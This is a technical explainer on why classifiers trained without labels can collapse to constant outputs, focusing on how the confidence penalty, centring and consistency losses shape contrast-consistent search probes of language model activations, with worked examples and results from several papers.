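# Collapse to constant outputs in classifiers trained without labels, and the role of confidence penalties

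## Why can a classifier trained without labels succeed by giving every input the same answer?

A classifier is a function that sorts inputs into a fixed set of classes, such as emails into spam and not spam, or statements into true and false. Most classifiers learn from labelled examples, which are inputs that a person has already assigned to the right class. Labels cost money, and for some questions nobody can supply them reliably, so for several decades researchers have also tried to train classifiers on the inputs alone. Without right answers, the training objective can only measure properties of the classifier's own outputs. A popular property is agreement. For example, two photographs of the same object should be assigned to the same class, whichever class that is.

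A classifier can score perfectly on this test without using the photographs at all. If it puts every photograph into class 1, two photographs of the same object always land in the same class. A *constant solution* is a setting of the classifier that gives every input the same output and still scores well on the training objective. *Collapse* happens when training reaches a constant solution, or one where nearly all inputs share an output. A common defence is to penalise unsure predictions, which rules out constant outputs that are unsure but still allows constant outputs that are confident.

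### What labels contribute

A modern classifier does not output a class directly. It computes a raw score for each class, the logit, and the softmax function converts these scores into probabilities. If the logits for $K$ classes are $a_1, \dots, a_K$, class $i$ receives the probability

$$y_i = \frac{e^{a_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{a_j}}$$

Every probability is positive, and together they sum to 1. Anyone who needs a definite answer takes the most probable class. *A Comprehensive Survey on Deep Clustering* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2022) uses the clustering terms "soft assignment" for the list of probabilities and "hard assignment" for the most probable class.

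Entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

$$H(y) = -\sum_{i=1}^{K} y_i \log y_i$$

With natural logarithms, a two-class output of 1 and 0 has entropy 0, an output of 0.8 and 0.2 has entropy 0.500, and an even split has entropy log 2, or 0.693, which is the maximum for two classes.

The standard supervised loss, cross-entropy, is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier gives to the correct class, averaged over the training examples. With two inputs from class A and two from class B, a classifier that gives each class a probability of 0.5 on every input has a loss of 0.693. One that always gives class A a probability of 0.99 has a loss of 0.01 on each class A input and 4.6 on each class B input, for an average of 2.3, and this average grows without limit as the probability approaches 1. Because the labels differ between inputs, no constant output gets below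 0.693 on these four examples, while a correct and confident classifier reaches 0.

An unsupervised loss depends only on the classifier's outputs, so swapping the true classes of the inputs doesn't change its value. Such a loss doesn't necessarily penalize a classifier for giving every input the same answer.

Cross-entropy does not prevent collapse when the labels come from the model. A model that predicts class A for every input, then trains on those predictions as labels, reaches a loss of 0 by continuing to output A. An explainer on AIhub describes an image classifier that learns from its own labels, whose designers prevented this by requiring the classes to contain similar numbers of images.

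### Consistency, confidence and balance

Many objectives for training without labels are sums of terms from a small stock.

A *consistency term* measures how far the outputs for related inputs depart from an expected relationship, such as equality. *Discovering Predictable Classifications* (Schmidhuber and Prelinger, 1992) gives each of two networks one input from a pair and sums the squared distance between their output vectors over all pairs. The related inputs can be two views of one object, a sound paired with a picture, or a word paired with the words before it. Other methods require complementary outputs. In contrast-consistent search (CCS), introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022), the related inputs are the same question answered "yes" and answered "no", and the probabilities that the two statements are true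 should add up to 1.

A *confidence penalty* is large when predictions are uncertain. The simplest version is the entropy of the output for each input, averaged over the dataset.

A *balance term* is small when the classifier uses the classes about equally across the whole dataset, or in proportions fixed beforehand. One such term is the negative entropy of the output vector averaged over all inputs. Schmidhuber and Prelinger instead used the squared error between each class's average output and $1/q$, where $q$ is the number of classes.

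The entropy versions of the confidence penalty and the balance term are easy to mix up because they use the same formula. The confidence penalty is the average of the entropies of the individual outputs, and training lowers it. The balance term is the entropy of the average output, which training raises.

### Four inputs and two classes

Two constant solutions matter most. The *undecided constant* gives every class equal probability, whatever the input, so in a two-class problem the output is always 0.5. The *one-class constant* assigns every input to the same class with full confidence.

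In the earlier example, the four inputs now form two pairs: inputs 1 and 2 are views of one object, and inputs 3 and 4 are views of another. The consistency term is the sum, over both pairs, of the squared difference between the two inputs' probabilities of class A.

| Probability of class A for inputs 1, 2, 3, 4 | Mean entropy per input (should be low) | Entropy of the average output (should be high) | Consistency term (should be low) |
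|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5: undecided constant | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1: one-class constant | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0: two of each class | 0 | 0.693 | 0 |

The consistency term is 0 in every row, so it excludes neither constant. Mean entropy has its worst value for the undecided constant and its best for the one-class constant, so a confidence penalty excludes only the undecided one. The entropy of the average output has its worst value for the one-class constant and its best for the undecided constant, whose average is an even split even though no single prediction favours a class. A balance term therefore excludes only the one-class constant. With both the confidence penalty and the balance term, the useful solution is the only row with the best value in every column.

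Under the complementary form of consistency used in CCS, the probabilities of "yes" and "no" to the same question should add up to 1. A probe that outputs 1 for every statement fails, because its two probabilities add up to 2, which makes the consistency term large. A probe that always outputs 0.5 still passes, as does one that accepts the "yes" statement and rejects the "no" statement for every question. This last probe gives the two statements different outputs, but it answers every question "yes".

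Constants in between the two extremes, such as 0.8 for every input, gain nothing. When all outputs are identical, their average is that same output, so the mean entropy and the entropy of the average are equal (0.500 each in this case). Suppose a loss is $a$ times the mean entropy minus $b$ times the entropy of the average, with both weights positive. The undecided constant scores $0.693(a-b)$, the one-class constant scores 0, and the even split of the four inputs scores $-0.693b$, which is lower than either. The weights do settle which constant is the better of the two. If the confidence penalty has the larger weight, the one-class constant beats the undecided one; if the balance term has, the order reverses. With equal weights every constant scores 0. (The difference between the two entropies is then the mutual information between input and class, a quantity that several clustering methods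 maximise.)

Consistency excludes neither constant, but it narrows down how the classifier can divide the data once confidence and balance require a division. There are six ways to put two of the four inputs into class A and two into class B. All six have the same mean entropy and the same entropy of the average, so confidence and balance can't distinguish between them. Only two of the six keep both pairs together, and those two are the same split with the class names exchanged.

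Bridle, Heading and MacKay described most of this in 1991 in *Unsupervised Classifiers, Mutual Information and 'Phantom Targets'*. They wanted outputs that were "decisive", meaning a clear class for each input, and "fair", meaning an even spread of inputs over the classes, and noted that either is trivial to achieve alone. They added that a classifier with too few constraints on its shape may trivially achieve both by cutting the data into equal parts regardless of natural groups. In a similar example, they drew 30 points from a single round cloud with no groups in it and trained a ten-class network to be decisive and fair. The network cut the space into regions with roughly equal numbers of points, so a high score on both criteria is not evidence that the classes exist.

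The table also doesn't show the difference between soft and hard assignments. If a classifier outputs 0.51 for class A on every input, its average output is also 0.51, and the entropy of that average matches the maximum to three decimal places. The classes are balanced by this measure, even though A is the most probable class for all four inputs. For this reason, Mahon and Lukasiewicz (2023), in *Hard Regularization to Prevent Deep Online Clustering Collapse without Data Augmentation*, argue that soft assignments are a poor measure of collapse and that a balance term should count hard ones. A confidence penalty partly reduces this discrepancy, because the soft average and the hard count nearly match once the outputs are near 0 or 1.

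### Two opposite uses of "confidence penalty"

A reader who searches for the phrase will mostly find the reverse of the definition above. Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017), in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*, penalise the network for being too sure. Their loss is cross-entropy minus a multiple of the output's entropy,

$$L = -\log p(y \mid x) - \beta H\big(p(\cdot \mid x)\big)$$

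summed over the training examples, so that a larger entropy lowers the loss and $\beta$ sets how strongly. *Self-Teaching Networks* (2019) uses "confidence penalization" in the same sense.

Pereyra and colleagues penalise confidence to reduce overfitting. A network that puts all its probability on one class for each training example has often memorised the examples, and the penalty counteracts this by favouring outputs that spread probability across classes. The reported gains are modest. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, test error fell from 1.28% with dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, to 1.17% with the confidence penalty. In machine translation, adding the penalty to dropout gave no measurable improvement.

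The confidence penalty improves supervised classifiers, and it is safe there because the labels still favor the correct class. In a two-class problem with $\beta$ set to 1, if the network can produce any output for each training example, the loss is lowest when the correct class gets a probability of about 0.78. A larger $\beta$ would bring the optimum closer to 0.5 but never to 0.5 itself. Without labels, if only a consistency term remains beside the penalty, the loss is lowest when the network gives every class equal probability on every input, because consistency is then perfect and entropy is at its maximum. A classifier at that optimum is useless because its output doesn't depend on the input.

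From here on, "confidence penalty" always means a term that is large when predictions are unsure.

### Early attempts to train by agreement

Schmidhuber and Prelinger built a pair of networks for cases like the sentence "Henrietta eats ...", where a listener cannot tell which word comes next but can predict that it will be something to eat. One network classifies the next word, and the other predicts that class from the words before it. If every word were in the same class, the prediction would always be right but would give no information about the next word. They therefore balanced the consistency term, which rewards agreement between the networks, against a second term that favours different classes for different inputs. They described the two goals as conflicting and, in general, not achievable together.

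A year later Virginia de Sa, in *Learning Classification with Unlabeled Data*, trained two classifiers on what she called different modalities, such as the sight of a cow and the sound of mooing. Each classifier's output served as the label for the other. The quantity to minimise was the disagreement error, the proportion of paired inputs that the two classifiers put into different classes. In the simplest case each modality delivers one number, $x_1$ or $x_2$, and each classifier is a single boundary, $b_1$ or $b_2$:

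$$E(b_1, b_2) = \Pr(x_1 < b_1,\ x_2 > b_2) + \Pr(x_1 > b_1,\ x_2 < b_2)$$

This expression was attractive because it contains no class labels. But if both boundaries lie below all of the data, both classifiers output the same class for every input, and the disagreement is exactly 0. No useful pair of boundaries can do better, and where the classes overlap it will do worse. De Sa addressed this in a footnote, writing that the real goal is a "non-trivial local minimum", a setting that is better than all its neighbours though not better than the constant output.

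De Sa's companion paper, *Minimizing Disagreement for Self-Supervised Classification*, gives the conditions for a local minimum at boundaries $b_1$ and $b_2$. Among pairs whose first member falls exactly on $b_1$, the second members must fall on either side of $b_2$ equally often. The same must hold with the modalities exchanged, and the error must curve upwards in every direction from $(b_1, b_2)$. De Sa warned that some data have no such minimum, even when a supervised method could find the best boundary.

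The method worked when she tested it on recordings of ten vowels from 75 speakers. Both classifiers received vowels from this dataset, always paired by class. Average accuracy was 60% before the disagreement stage, 75% after it, and 76% after a second round. When she paired the vowel classes at random, so that every [a] in one modality came with, for example, an [i] in the other, accuracy reached 79%, because vowels that sound alike in one modality now had clearly different partners. A closely related supervised algorithm scored 80%. All of these figures are for the training data.

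De Sa's *Sensory Modality Segregation*, a later paper on the same algorithm, identifies the trivial minima as those where "both modalities only ever output one class". It explains that the algorithm rescales the weights into the class outputs at every step to discourage training from running away towards these minima.

The same situation arises in representation learning, where a network produces features instead of classes. According to Meta AI's *Demystifying a key self-supervised learning technique*, a network trained only on matching pairs could reduce its loss to zero, the lowest possible value, by mapping every input to the same point, but such training can also converge to a useful local minimum.

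The useful minimum becomes shallower and narrower as the two modalities become more correlated within each class, because the classifiers can then agree about features unrelated to the class. De Sa's later paper shows this by starting with modalities that are independent once the class is known and then increasing the correlation. Her experiment with recordings of five spoken syllables and film of the speaker's lips supports the finding. She split the sound features and the lip features into two halves each, moved one half at a time to the other modality's side, and compared the result with discarding that half. Discarding it worked better in three of the four cases and made no significant difference in the fourth, which involved one half of the sound features. Moving the other half of the sound features to the lip-reading side gave worse results than discarding it, although a supervised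 classifier did much better with those same features included.

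## How does a confidence penalty stop a probe of a language model from answering 0.5 to everything?

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) trains a probe, a small classifier whose inputs are a language model's internal activations, to give the "Yes" and "No" answers to each question probabilities that sum to 1. A probe that outputs 0.5 for every answer meets this requirement, so CCS adds to the training loss a confidence penalty that shrinks as the two probabilities move apart. The penalty is the same whichever probability is higher, so it still allows a probe that answers "Yes" to every question. CCS excludes that probe by preprocessing the activations before training.

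A language model's text can be false even when the model contains the information needed to answer correctly. A model trained to imitate people may repeat their misconceptions, and one trained on human ratings may produce errors that the raters can't detect. Human labels don't solve this problem for questions that people can't judge, so Burns and colleagues developed a method that needs no labels.

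### From a question to an answer

CCS starts by turning each question into a contrast pair. "Are cats mammals?" becomes "Are cats mammals? Yes", written $x^+$, and "Are cats mammals? No", written $x^-$. Exactly one of the two is true. Other tasks can use different opposites as endings, such as "positive" and "negative" for a film review.

The language model then processes both statements, computing a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. CCS normally uses the activations of the last token at the last layer, written $\phi(x)$. Training changes only the probe, not the language model.

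The activations of $x^+$ and $x^-$ differ for two main reasons: one text ends in "Yes" and the other in "No", and one statement is true and the other false. Only the second difference helps to answer the question. To remove the first, CCS centres the two groups separately, subtracting the average "Yes" activations $\mu^+$ from every "Yes" statement and the average "No" activations $\mu^-$ from every "No" statement:

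$$\tilde\phi(x_i^+) = \phi(x_i^+) - \mu^+, \qquad \tilde\phi(x_i^-) = \phi(x_i^-) - \mu^-$$

Burns and colleagues also rescale the activations but consider this less essential. The version in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) divides each group by its standard deviation.

The probe multiplies each centred activation by a weight, adds the results together with a constant $b$, and passes this score through the sigmoid function:

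$$p(x) = \sigma\big(\theta^\top \tilde\phi(x) + b\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The sigmoid turns a score of 0 into a probability of 0.5, large positive scores into probabilities near 1, and large negative scores into probabilities near 0. With $p^+$ and $p^-$ for the probabilities that the "Yes" and "No" statements are true, the loss for one question is

$$L = (p^+ + p^- - 1)^2 + \min(p^+, p^-)^2$$

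and CCS minimises the average over all questions. The first term is the consistency loss. The second is the confidence penalty, which reaches 0 when the probe gives at least one of the two statements a probability of 0. For example, $p^+ = 0.9$ and $p^- = 0.2$ give a consistency loss of 0.01 and a confidence penalty of 0.04.

After training, $p^+$ and $1 - p^-$ are two estimates of the probability that the answer is "Yes", and they may differ slightly. CCS averages them:

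$$\tilde p = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p^+ + 1 - p^-\big)$$

In the example this gives 0.85, and the answer is "Yes" because 0.85 is above 0.5.

Training starts from random weights, and different starts can lead to different probes. Burns and colleagues train ten times and keep the run with the lowest loss, a choice that requires no labels. How much the start matters depends on the data. In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) trained probes from 30 random starts on one layer of the model Llama-2-7b. The probes averaged 87% accuracy on film reviews, with almost no variation, and 71% on a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another, with a standard deviation of 14 points. Schouten and Bloem also recast CCS as an eigenproblem, a standard linear algebra problem that can be solved directly. This method gives similar accuracy and needs no random start.

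Even with the confidence penalty, exchanging $p^+$ and $p^-$ leaves the loss unchanged, so a probe that answers every question correctly has the same loss as one that answers every question wrongly. *A Little Confidence Goes a Long Way* (2024) describes a related method, Glia, with the same symmetry, and notes that the random starting weights decide which label means true. Burns and colleagues evaluated their probe by computing its accuracy under both readings and reporting the higher one. They also suggested a way to identify the false group without labels. Suppose the probe puts "cats are mammals" and "cats are reptiles" into different groups. One of the two must then be false, so the combined statement "cats are mammals and cats are reptiles" is also false, and the group it lands in is the false one. This works only if the language model can handle "and". Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang,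 in *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, later used such combined statements to make CCS fully unsupervised.

### The loss of a constant probe

If a probe gives every statement the same probability $p$, its loss is

$$L(p) = (2p - 1)^2 + p^2 = 5p^2 - 4p + 1$$

The table lists the two terms for five values of $p$. Its last column uses a corrected loss, explained below.

| Probability for every statement | Consistency loss | Confidence penalty | CCS loss | Symmetric CCS loss |
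|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.6 | 0.04 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

If a probe gives the same output for everything, the consistency loss is 0 only when that output is 0.5. The confidence penalty is 0 only when the output is 0, which amounts to calling both "cats are mammals" and its opposite false. No constant output makes both terms 0, so the lowest their sum can be for a constant is 0.2, at $p = 0.4$.

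This makes 0.2 a useful baseline. A trained probe with a higher loss on new questions does worse on its own objective than a probe that ignores its input. It can still have good accuracy, because a few confident but inconsistent pairs can raise the average loss a lot. A constant probe has no useful accuracy, because its $p^+$ and $p^-$ are equal and cancel in the averaged prediction. That prediction is then exactly 0.5 for every question, even if the probe outputs 0.4 or 0.

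The minimum lies below 0.5 because the confidence penalty rewards probabilities near 0 but not those near 1, an asymmetry that Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*. It affects ordinary predictions as well as constants. The pair $p^+ = 0.9$, $p^- = 0.2$ from the earlier example has a loss of 0.05. Replacing each probability by its distance from 1 gives 0.1 and 0.8. This pair is just as confident and consistent, so there is no reason to favour it, yet its loss under the original formula is only 0.02.

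Farquhar and colleagues correct this by including the distance from 1 in the penalty:

$$L_{\text{conf}}^{\text{sym}} = \min\{p^+,\ p^-,\ 1-p^+,\ 1-p^-\}^2$$

Both pairs now have a loss of 0.02. The correction removes the downward bias, so the best constants are 0.4 and 0.6, which are equally far from 0.5. Each still has the baseline loss of 0.2.

### Why training moves away from the constant

If a probe had to give every statement the same probability, the confidence penalty would only shift its output from 0.5 to 0.4. But a trained probe can give the two statements in a pair different probabilities, which lowers the loss further. Changing a pair's probabilities from 0.4 and 0.4 to 0.5 and 0.3 leaves their sum, and so the consistency loss, unchanged, but reduces the confidence penalty from 0.16 to 0.09. Changing them to 0.3 and 0.5 has the same effect. The loss can keep falling until one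 statement has a probability of 1 and the other has a probability of 0.

A linear probe can't move each pair freely, because all pairs share the same weights. Centring ensures that it can still leave the constant. Suppose the weights are all 0, so that every statement receives the same probability $p$, and then change the weights slightly. Let $\delta^+$ and $\delta^-$ be the resulting changes in the two probabilities of a pair. Small changes in probability are proportional to changes in the score, and the centred activations average zero in each group, so $\delta^+$ averages approximately zero over all questions, and so does $\delta^-$. The average consistency loss therefore stays the same to a first approximation. The smaller probability in each pair falls by half the gap between $\delta^+$ and $\delta^-$, on average, and the loss changes by about

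$$-p \times \text{average of } |\delta^+ - \delta^-|$$

This is negative if the new weights separate the members of at least one pair. A constant between 0 and 1 is therefore not a local minimum, as long as some "Yes" and "No" statements still have different activations after centring. The formula rewards any separation, whether it reflects truth or some other difference between the statements. Farquhar and colleagues prove that any way of dividing questions into two groups can reach the best possible loss.

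Without the confidence penalty, a probe can lower its loss by shrinking its weights. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) notes that the size of a linear probe's weights alone controls its confidence. When the outputs are already close to 0.5 and $b$ is 0, halving all the weights cuts the consistency loss to about a quarter, whichever direction the weights point in, and setting them to 0 removes it.

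Schouten and Bloem identify a second way for a probe to output 0.5 for every training statement. Its weights can be nonzero but orthogonal to the activation vectors of all the training statements, so every score is 0. Such weights always exist when there are fewer training statements than activations per statement, which is common with small datasets. The confidence penalty discourages both ways of reaching 0.5, since a probe that outputs 0.5 for all the training statements has a loss of 0.25. Schouten and Bloem also removed one loss at a time, and their results suggest that the penalty helps for other reasons too.

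*Mechanistically Guided LoRA Improves Paraphrase Consistency in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes a case in which training on consistency alone failed. The researchers wanted a model that answers questions about medical images to give the same answer when a question is reworded. They first trained it only to reduce the difference between its output probabilities for paraphrases, hoping it would settle on the correct answers. Instead, it learned to give the same answer to every question. A confidence penalty wouldn't have ruled out this solution, because the model can be fully confident in the repeated answer. The researchers added an accuracy loss, which requires labels, and weighted it equally with the consistency loss. In preliminary experiments, lower weights for accuracy risked partial collapse.

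### The probe that answers "Yes" to every question

A probe that outputs $p^+ = 1$ and $p^- = 0$ for every question has a loss of 0, even in the symmetric version, although it detects only whether the text ends in "Yes" or "No".

Centring prevents this for a linear probe. In an invented example, each statement has a single activation. The ending contributes 10 for "Yes" and −10 for "No", and truth contributes 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one.

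| Correct answer | "Yes" statement | "No" statement | "Yes" statement, centred | "No" statement, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 11 | −11 | 1 | −1 |
| No | 9 | −9 | −1 | 1 |
| Yes | 11 | −11 | 1 | −1 |
| No | 9 | −9 | −1 | 1 |

On the original activations, a probe with a weight of 3 and $b = 0$ gives scores of at least 27 for the "Yes" statements and at most −27 for the "No" statements. Its loss is almost exactly 0, and it answers "Yes" four times. After centring, the scores are 3 and −3, which correspond to probabilities of about 0.95 and 0.05. The loss is 0.002, and the answers are "Yes", "No", "Yes", "No". A weight of −3 would give the same loss but make all four answers wrong, because of the same ambiguity about true and false.

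The general argument takes three steps. The averaged prediction is above 0.5 exactly when $p^+$ is larger than $p^-$. Because the sigmoid always rises with the score, this happens exactly when the "Yes" statement has the higher score. The difference between the two scores for question $i$ is

$$d_i = \theta^\top\big(\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \tilde\phi(x_i^-)\big)$$

where $b$ has cancelled out. Each group of centred activations sums to zero over the training set, so the differences do too:

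$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i = \theta^\top\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\phi(x_i^+) - \sum_{i=1}^{n}\tilde\phi(x_i^-)\right) = 0$$

If the probe answers "Yes" to every question, every $d_i$ is positive, so their sum can't be zero. The same reasoning rules out "No" to every question. The differences can all be zero, but then the probe gives equal probabilities within every pair and has a loss of at least 0.2, so the confidence penalty prevents this outcome.

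Centring therefore acts partly as a balance term, though it is applied to the inputs and isn't a term in the loss. It doesn't force the probe to answer "Yes" half the time, because the differences only have to sum to zero. With 100 questions, a probe could answer "Yes" 99 times with a difference of 6 each time, as for a pair with scores of 3 and −3. The last difference would then have to be −594, which a linear probe can produce only if the hundredth question has very unusual activations. Moderate imbalances are much easier to reach, so the method can still fit data whose answers are somewhat uneven, although centring has a drawback in that case.

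The derivation covers only the training set. If a new set of questions is centred with the training set's averages, its differences can sum to something other than zero, and a probe may then answer every question the same way. When Burns and colleagues tested probes on other datasets, they centred each dataset separately.

The argument also requires the probe to be linear. Subtracting each group's average gives the "Yes" and "No" activations the same average, but they can still differ in other ways, such as how widely they spread around it. A nonlinear probe could use such a difference to detect the ending. Farquhar and colleagues therefore say that normalisation only partly removes the distinction between the two endings.

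### The 2022 experiments

Burns and colleagues tested CCS on six language models and ten datasets. The tasks included judging the sentiment of reviews, choosing the topic of a text, deciding whether one sentence follows from another, and picking the right ending for a story. They took 1,000 examples from each dataset, or 500 for the smallest, with equal numbers of the two answers. They trained on 60% of the examples and tested on the other 40%, using an average of nine prompts per dataset.

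Burns and colleagues mainly compared CCS with calibrated zero-shot prompting. In plain zero-shot prompting, the researcher asks the model the question and takes the answer to which it assigns the higher probability. Calibration moves the threshold so that half of the predictions fall on each side, which suits balanced datasets. They also trained a logistic regression probe on the same centred activations, using labels, to estimate the best that CCS could achieve. The table gives the average accuracy in percent.

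| Model | Calibrated zero-shot | CCS | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 64.3 | 62.1 | 79.8 |
| DeBERTa | 76.3 | 78.5 | 86.1 |
| GPT-J | 56.0 | 61.7 | 78.1 |
| T5 | 58.8 | 71.5 | 84.6 |
| UnifiedQA | 80.4 | 82.1 | 89.8 |
| Mean of these five | 67.2 | 71.2 | 83.7 |

The means exclude the sixth model, T0, because its developers had trained it on nine of the ten datasets. On T0, CCS reached 77.6%, compared with 90.5% for calibrated zero-shot prompting.

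CCS beat the zero-shot baseline by 4 points on average, but most of this came from T5, and the average gain over the other four models was just under 2 points. The scoring method also helps CCS slightly when its answers are close to random. Coin flips on 400 test questions, scored by the better of the two readings, would get about 52% on average. CCS was less sensitive to the wording of the prompt, with an average standard deviation of 3.2 points across prompts, compared with 6.1 for calibrated zero-shot prompting.

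Burns and colleagues also put a series of wrongly answered questions before the real one, to see whether this would make the model's output less accurate without affecting the probe. For UnifiedQA, calibrated zero-shot accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. They saw similar behaviour when the added questions had correct answers, so the unusual format may have caused the drop. This weakens the result as evidence that the probe finds knowledge that the output doesn't show.

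A simpler method, with neither a consistency loss nor a confidence penalty, did nearly as well as CCS, averaging 70.1% on the same five models. It subtracts the centred "No" activations from the centred "Yes" activations of each pair, finds the direction in which these differences vary most, and splits the questions at zero along that direction. The differences average zero for the reason derived above, so the questions can't all fall on the same side. Choosing a direction with high variance keeps the method from answering 0.5 to everything. Contrast pairs and centring may therefore account for much of the accuracy of CCS.

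### Testing probes with opposite statements

*Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) extends CCS by using pairs of opposite statements to check whether a probe's answers are consistent. Sadiekh and colleagues collected matching safe and harmful statements, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields" and "Women are too emotional to lead". They added "Yes" and "No" to each statement and trained a probe with the original CCS loss, including its downward bias. Their extension consists of two measures that they apply after training.

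One of them, the contradiction index, is high when the probe accepts both statements or rejects both:

$$CI = p(\text{safe, Yes})\,p(\text{harmful, Yes}) + p(\text{safe, No})\,p(\text{harmful, No})$$

The contradiction index is 0 for a probe that fully accepts the safe statement and rejects the harmful one, 0.5 for a probe that always answers 0.5, and 1 for a probe that answers "Yes" to every statement. It can therefore reveal a constant answer that the CCS loss allows. The other measure, polar consistency, compares the probability of "Yes" for one statement with that of "No" for its opposite. It is 0 both for the ideal probe and for one that always answers 0.5. Sadiekh and colleagues introduced the contradiction index partly because polar consistency can miss probes whose outputs stay close to 0.5.

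The study tested 16 models with between 110 million and 9 billion parameters. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, 28% of layers separated safe from harmful statements with at least 75% accuracy, compared with only 1.6% in smaller models. The control replaced the word "not" with the meaningless string "ttt", which removes the opposition between statements that differ only in that word. In the larger models, the contradiction index differed by 0.322 on average between the data with "not" and the control, but by only 0.073 between pairs that used negation and pairs that also included rewording. This supports the claim that the index responds to real opposition in meaning. However, the analysis included only models whose probes had reached 62.5% accuracy in some group of layers, and selecting those models required labels.

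Even accurate probes were often far from certain. Among the larger models, probes with an accuracy of at least 75% had a median contradiction index of 0.410, much closer to the 0.5 of a probe that always answers 0.5 than to 0. This is possible because accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 a prediction falls. For example, a probe that gives "Yes" a probability of 0.6 for every safe statement and 0.4 for every harmful one, with the reverse for "No", classifies everything correctly but has an index of 0.48.

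## Is preventing collapse the only reason the confidence penalty helps such probes?

Preventing collapse is probably not the only reason the confidence penalty helps. The penalty also influences which feature of the activations a probe picks up, and this seems to matter more for accuracy. When Schouten and Bloem blocked the 0.5 solution by other means, probes trained on the consistency loss alone still did badly. On the same datasets, the confidence penalty alone worked almost as well as the full CCS loss.

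### Blocking 0.5 without a penalty

A linear probe's weights define a direction in activation space. A statement's score is its position along that direction, multiplied by the length of the weight vector. Schouten and Bloem leave out the constant $b$, so the sign of each score depends only on the direction.

Such a probe can output 0.5 for every training statement if its weights are 0 or if they point in a direction along which the statements don't vary. Schouten and Bloem ruled out both cases. They fixed the length of the weight vector at 1, which excludes zero weights. They also used singular value decomposition to find the directions in which the training statements vary, and gave the probe only the positions along those directions. If the penalty helped only by excluding the 0.5 solution, the consistency loss with these two changes should perform about as well as CCS.

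The test used layer 16 of Llama-2-7b, with the symmetric confidence penalty and 30 random starts for each condition. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent.

| Dataset | CCS | Confidence penalty alone | Consistency loss alone | Consistency loss, both routes closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparisons | 100 | 100 | 66 | 59 |
| Spanish–English translations | 99 | 96 | 64 | 74 |
| Cities and their countries | 99 | 98 | 70 | 67 |
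| Amazon product reviews | 93 | 94 | 67 | 64 |
| IMDB film reviews | 87 | 81 | 60 | 58 |

Closing both routes improved accuracy on only one dataset, the translations, where the standard deviation between starts was 14 points. Closing one route at a time didn't help much either, and the best result was 77%, on the cities. Adding both changes to the full CCS loss made almost no difference.

A probe can reach 60 to 70% accuracy without any training, so a result in that range isn't necessarily a partial success. *Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (Fry, Fallows and colleagues, 2023) found that probes with random weights averaged 64% on five datasets, two of which were also Amazon and IMDB reviews. The comparison is rough because that study used different language models and scored each probe by the better of its two readings.

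Schouten and Bloem conclude that the confidence penalty does more than prevent the degenerate solution. This holds if the degenerate solution means outputting exactly 0.5 for every statement, but their two changes don't exclude probes that come close to it. If the statements vary only slightly along some direction, a probe with a weight vector of length 1 in that direction still outputs nearly 0.5 for every statement. Whether the penalty does more than prevent collapse therefore depends partly on whether such a probe counts as collapsed. The experiment also covers only one layer of one model, and only the five datasets on which CCS already performed reliably.

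### Why the confidence penalty didn't collapse on its own

Burns and colleagues warned that the confidence penalty alone also has a degenerate solution. Their probe includes the constant $b$, and a very negative $b$ pushes every probability towards 0, where the penalty disappears. Schouten and Bloem's probe can't do this because its inputs are centred and it has no $b$, so its scores average zero over the training set. If all the scores are equal, they must all be 0. The only constant probability this probe can produce on the training set is therefore 0.5, which the penalty excludes because it is highest there.

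The penalty allows another useless solution. A probe could give both statements a probability of 1 for half of the questions and a probability of 0 for the other half. The scores can then average zero, and the symmetric penalty is 0 because every probability is extreme. But the probe has only sorted the questions into two groups, perhaps long reviews and short ones, and doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. The consistency loss excludes this solution because the two probabilities add up to 2 or 0 instead of 1.

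Training on the penalty alone can therefore work only if true and false answers differ more strongly than the questions do. This is plausible here because the activations came from the answer token, where the two statements in a pair differ. On IMDB, removing the consistency loss lowered performance by 6 points and raised the standard deviation across starts from almost zero to 9 points, possibly because other differences between the examples were strong enough to interfere.

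### Small scores look consistent

Two probabilities near 0.5 have a low consistency loss no matter how the statements are related. The table compares two invented directions, each scored on a single contrast pair.

| | Direction A | Direction B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores of the two statements | 0.1 and 0.1 | 3 and −2 |
| Probabilities | 0.525 and 0.525 | 0.953 and 0.119 |
| Consistency loss | 0.0025 | 0.0052 |
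| Symmetric confidence penalty | 0.226 | 0.002 |

Direction B clearly separates the two statements, while direction A doesn't separate them at all. The consistency loss is still lower for A because A's scores are so small. Adding the confidence penalty reverses the order, giving a total loss of 0.228 for A and 0.007 for B.

Schouten and Bloem argue that, besides preventing collapse, the confidence penalty helps by turning the probe towards directions in which the activations vary a lot. When the length of the weight vector is fixed, the probe can only become more confident by turning towards such a direction. Two large scores are unlikely to cancel by accident, so a low consistency loss is then evidence of a real contrast between the statements.

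To test this, they compared the trained directions with the principal components of the activations. The first principal component is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one has the greatest variance among directions at right angles to those before it. On IMDB, probes trained only on the confidence penalty had an average cosine similarity of over 0.5 with the first component, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means a right angle. A random direction in Llama-2-7b's 4,096-dimensional activation space would average about 0.01. Probes trained only on consistency had almost no weight in the leading components, and CCS probes fell in between.

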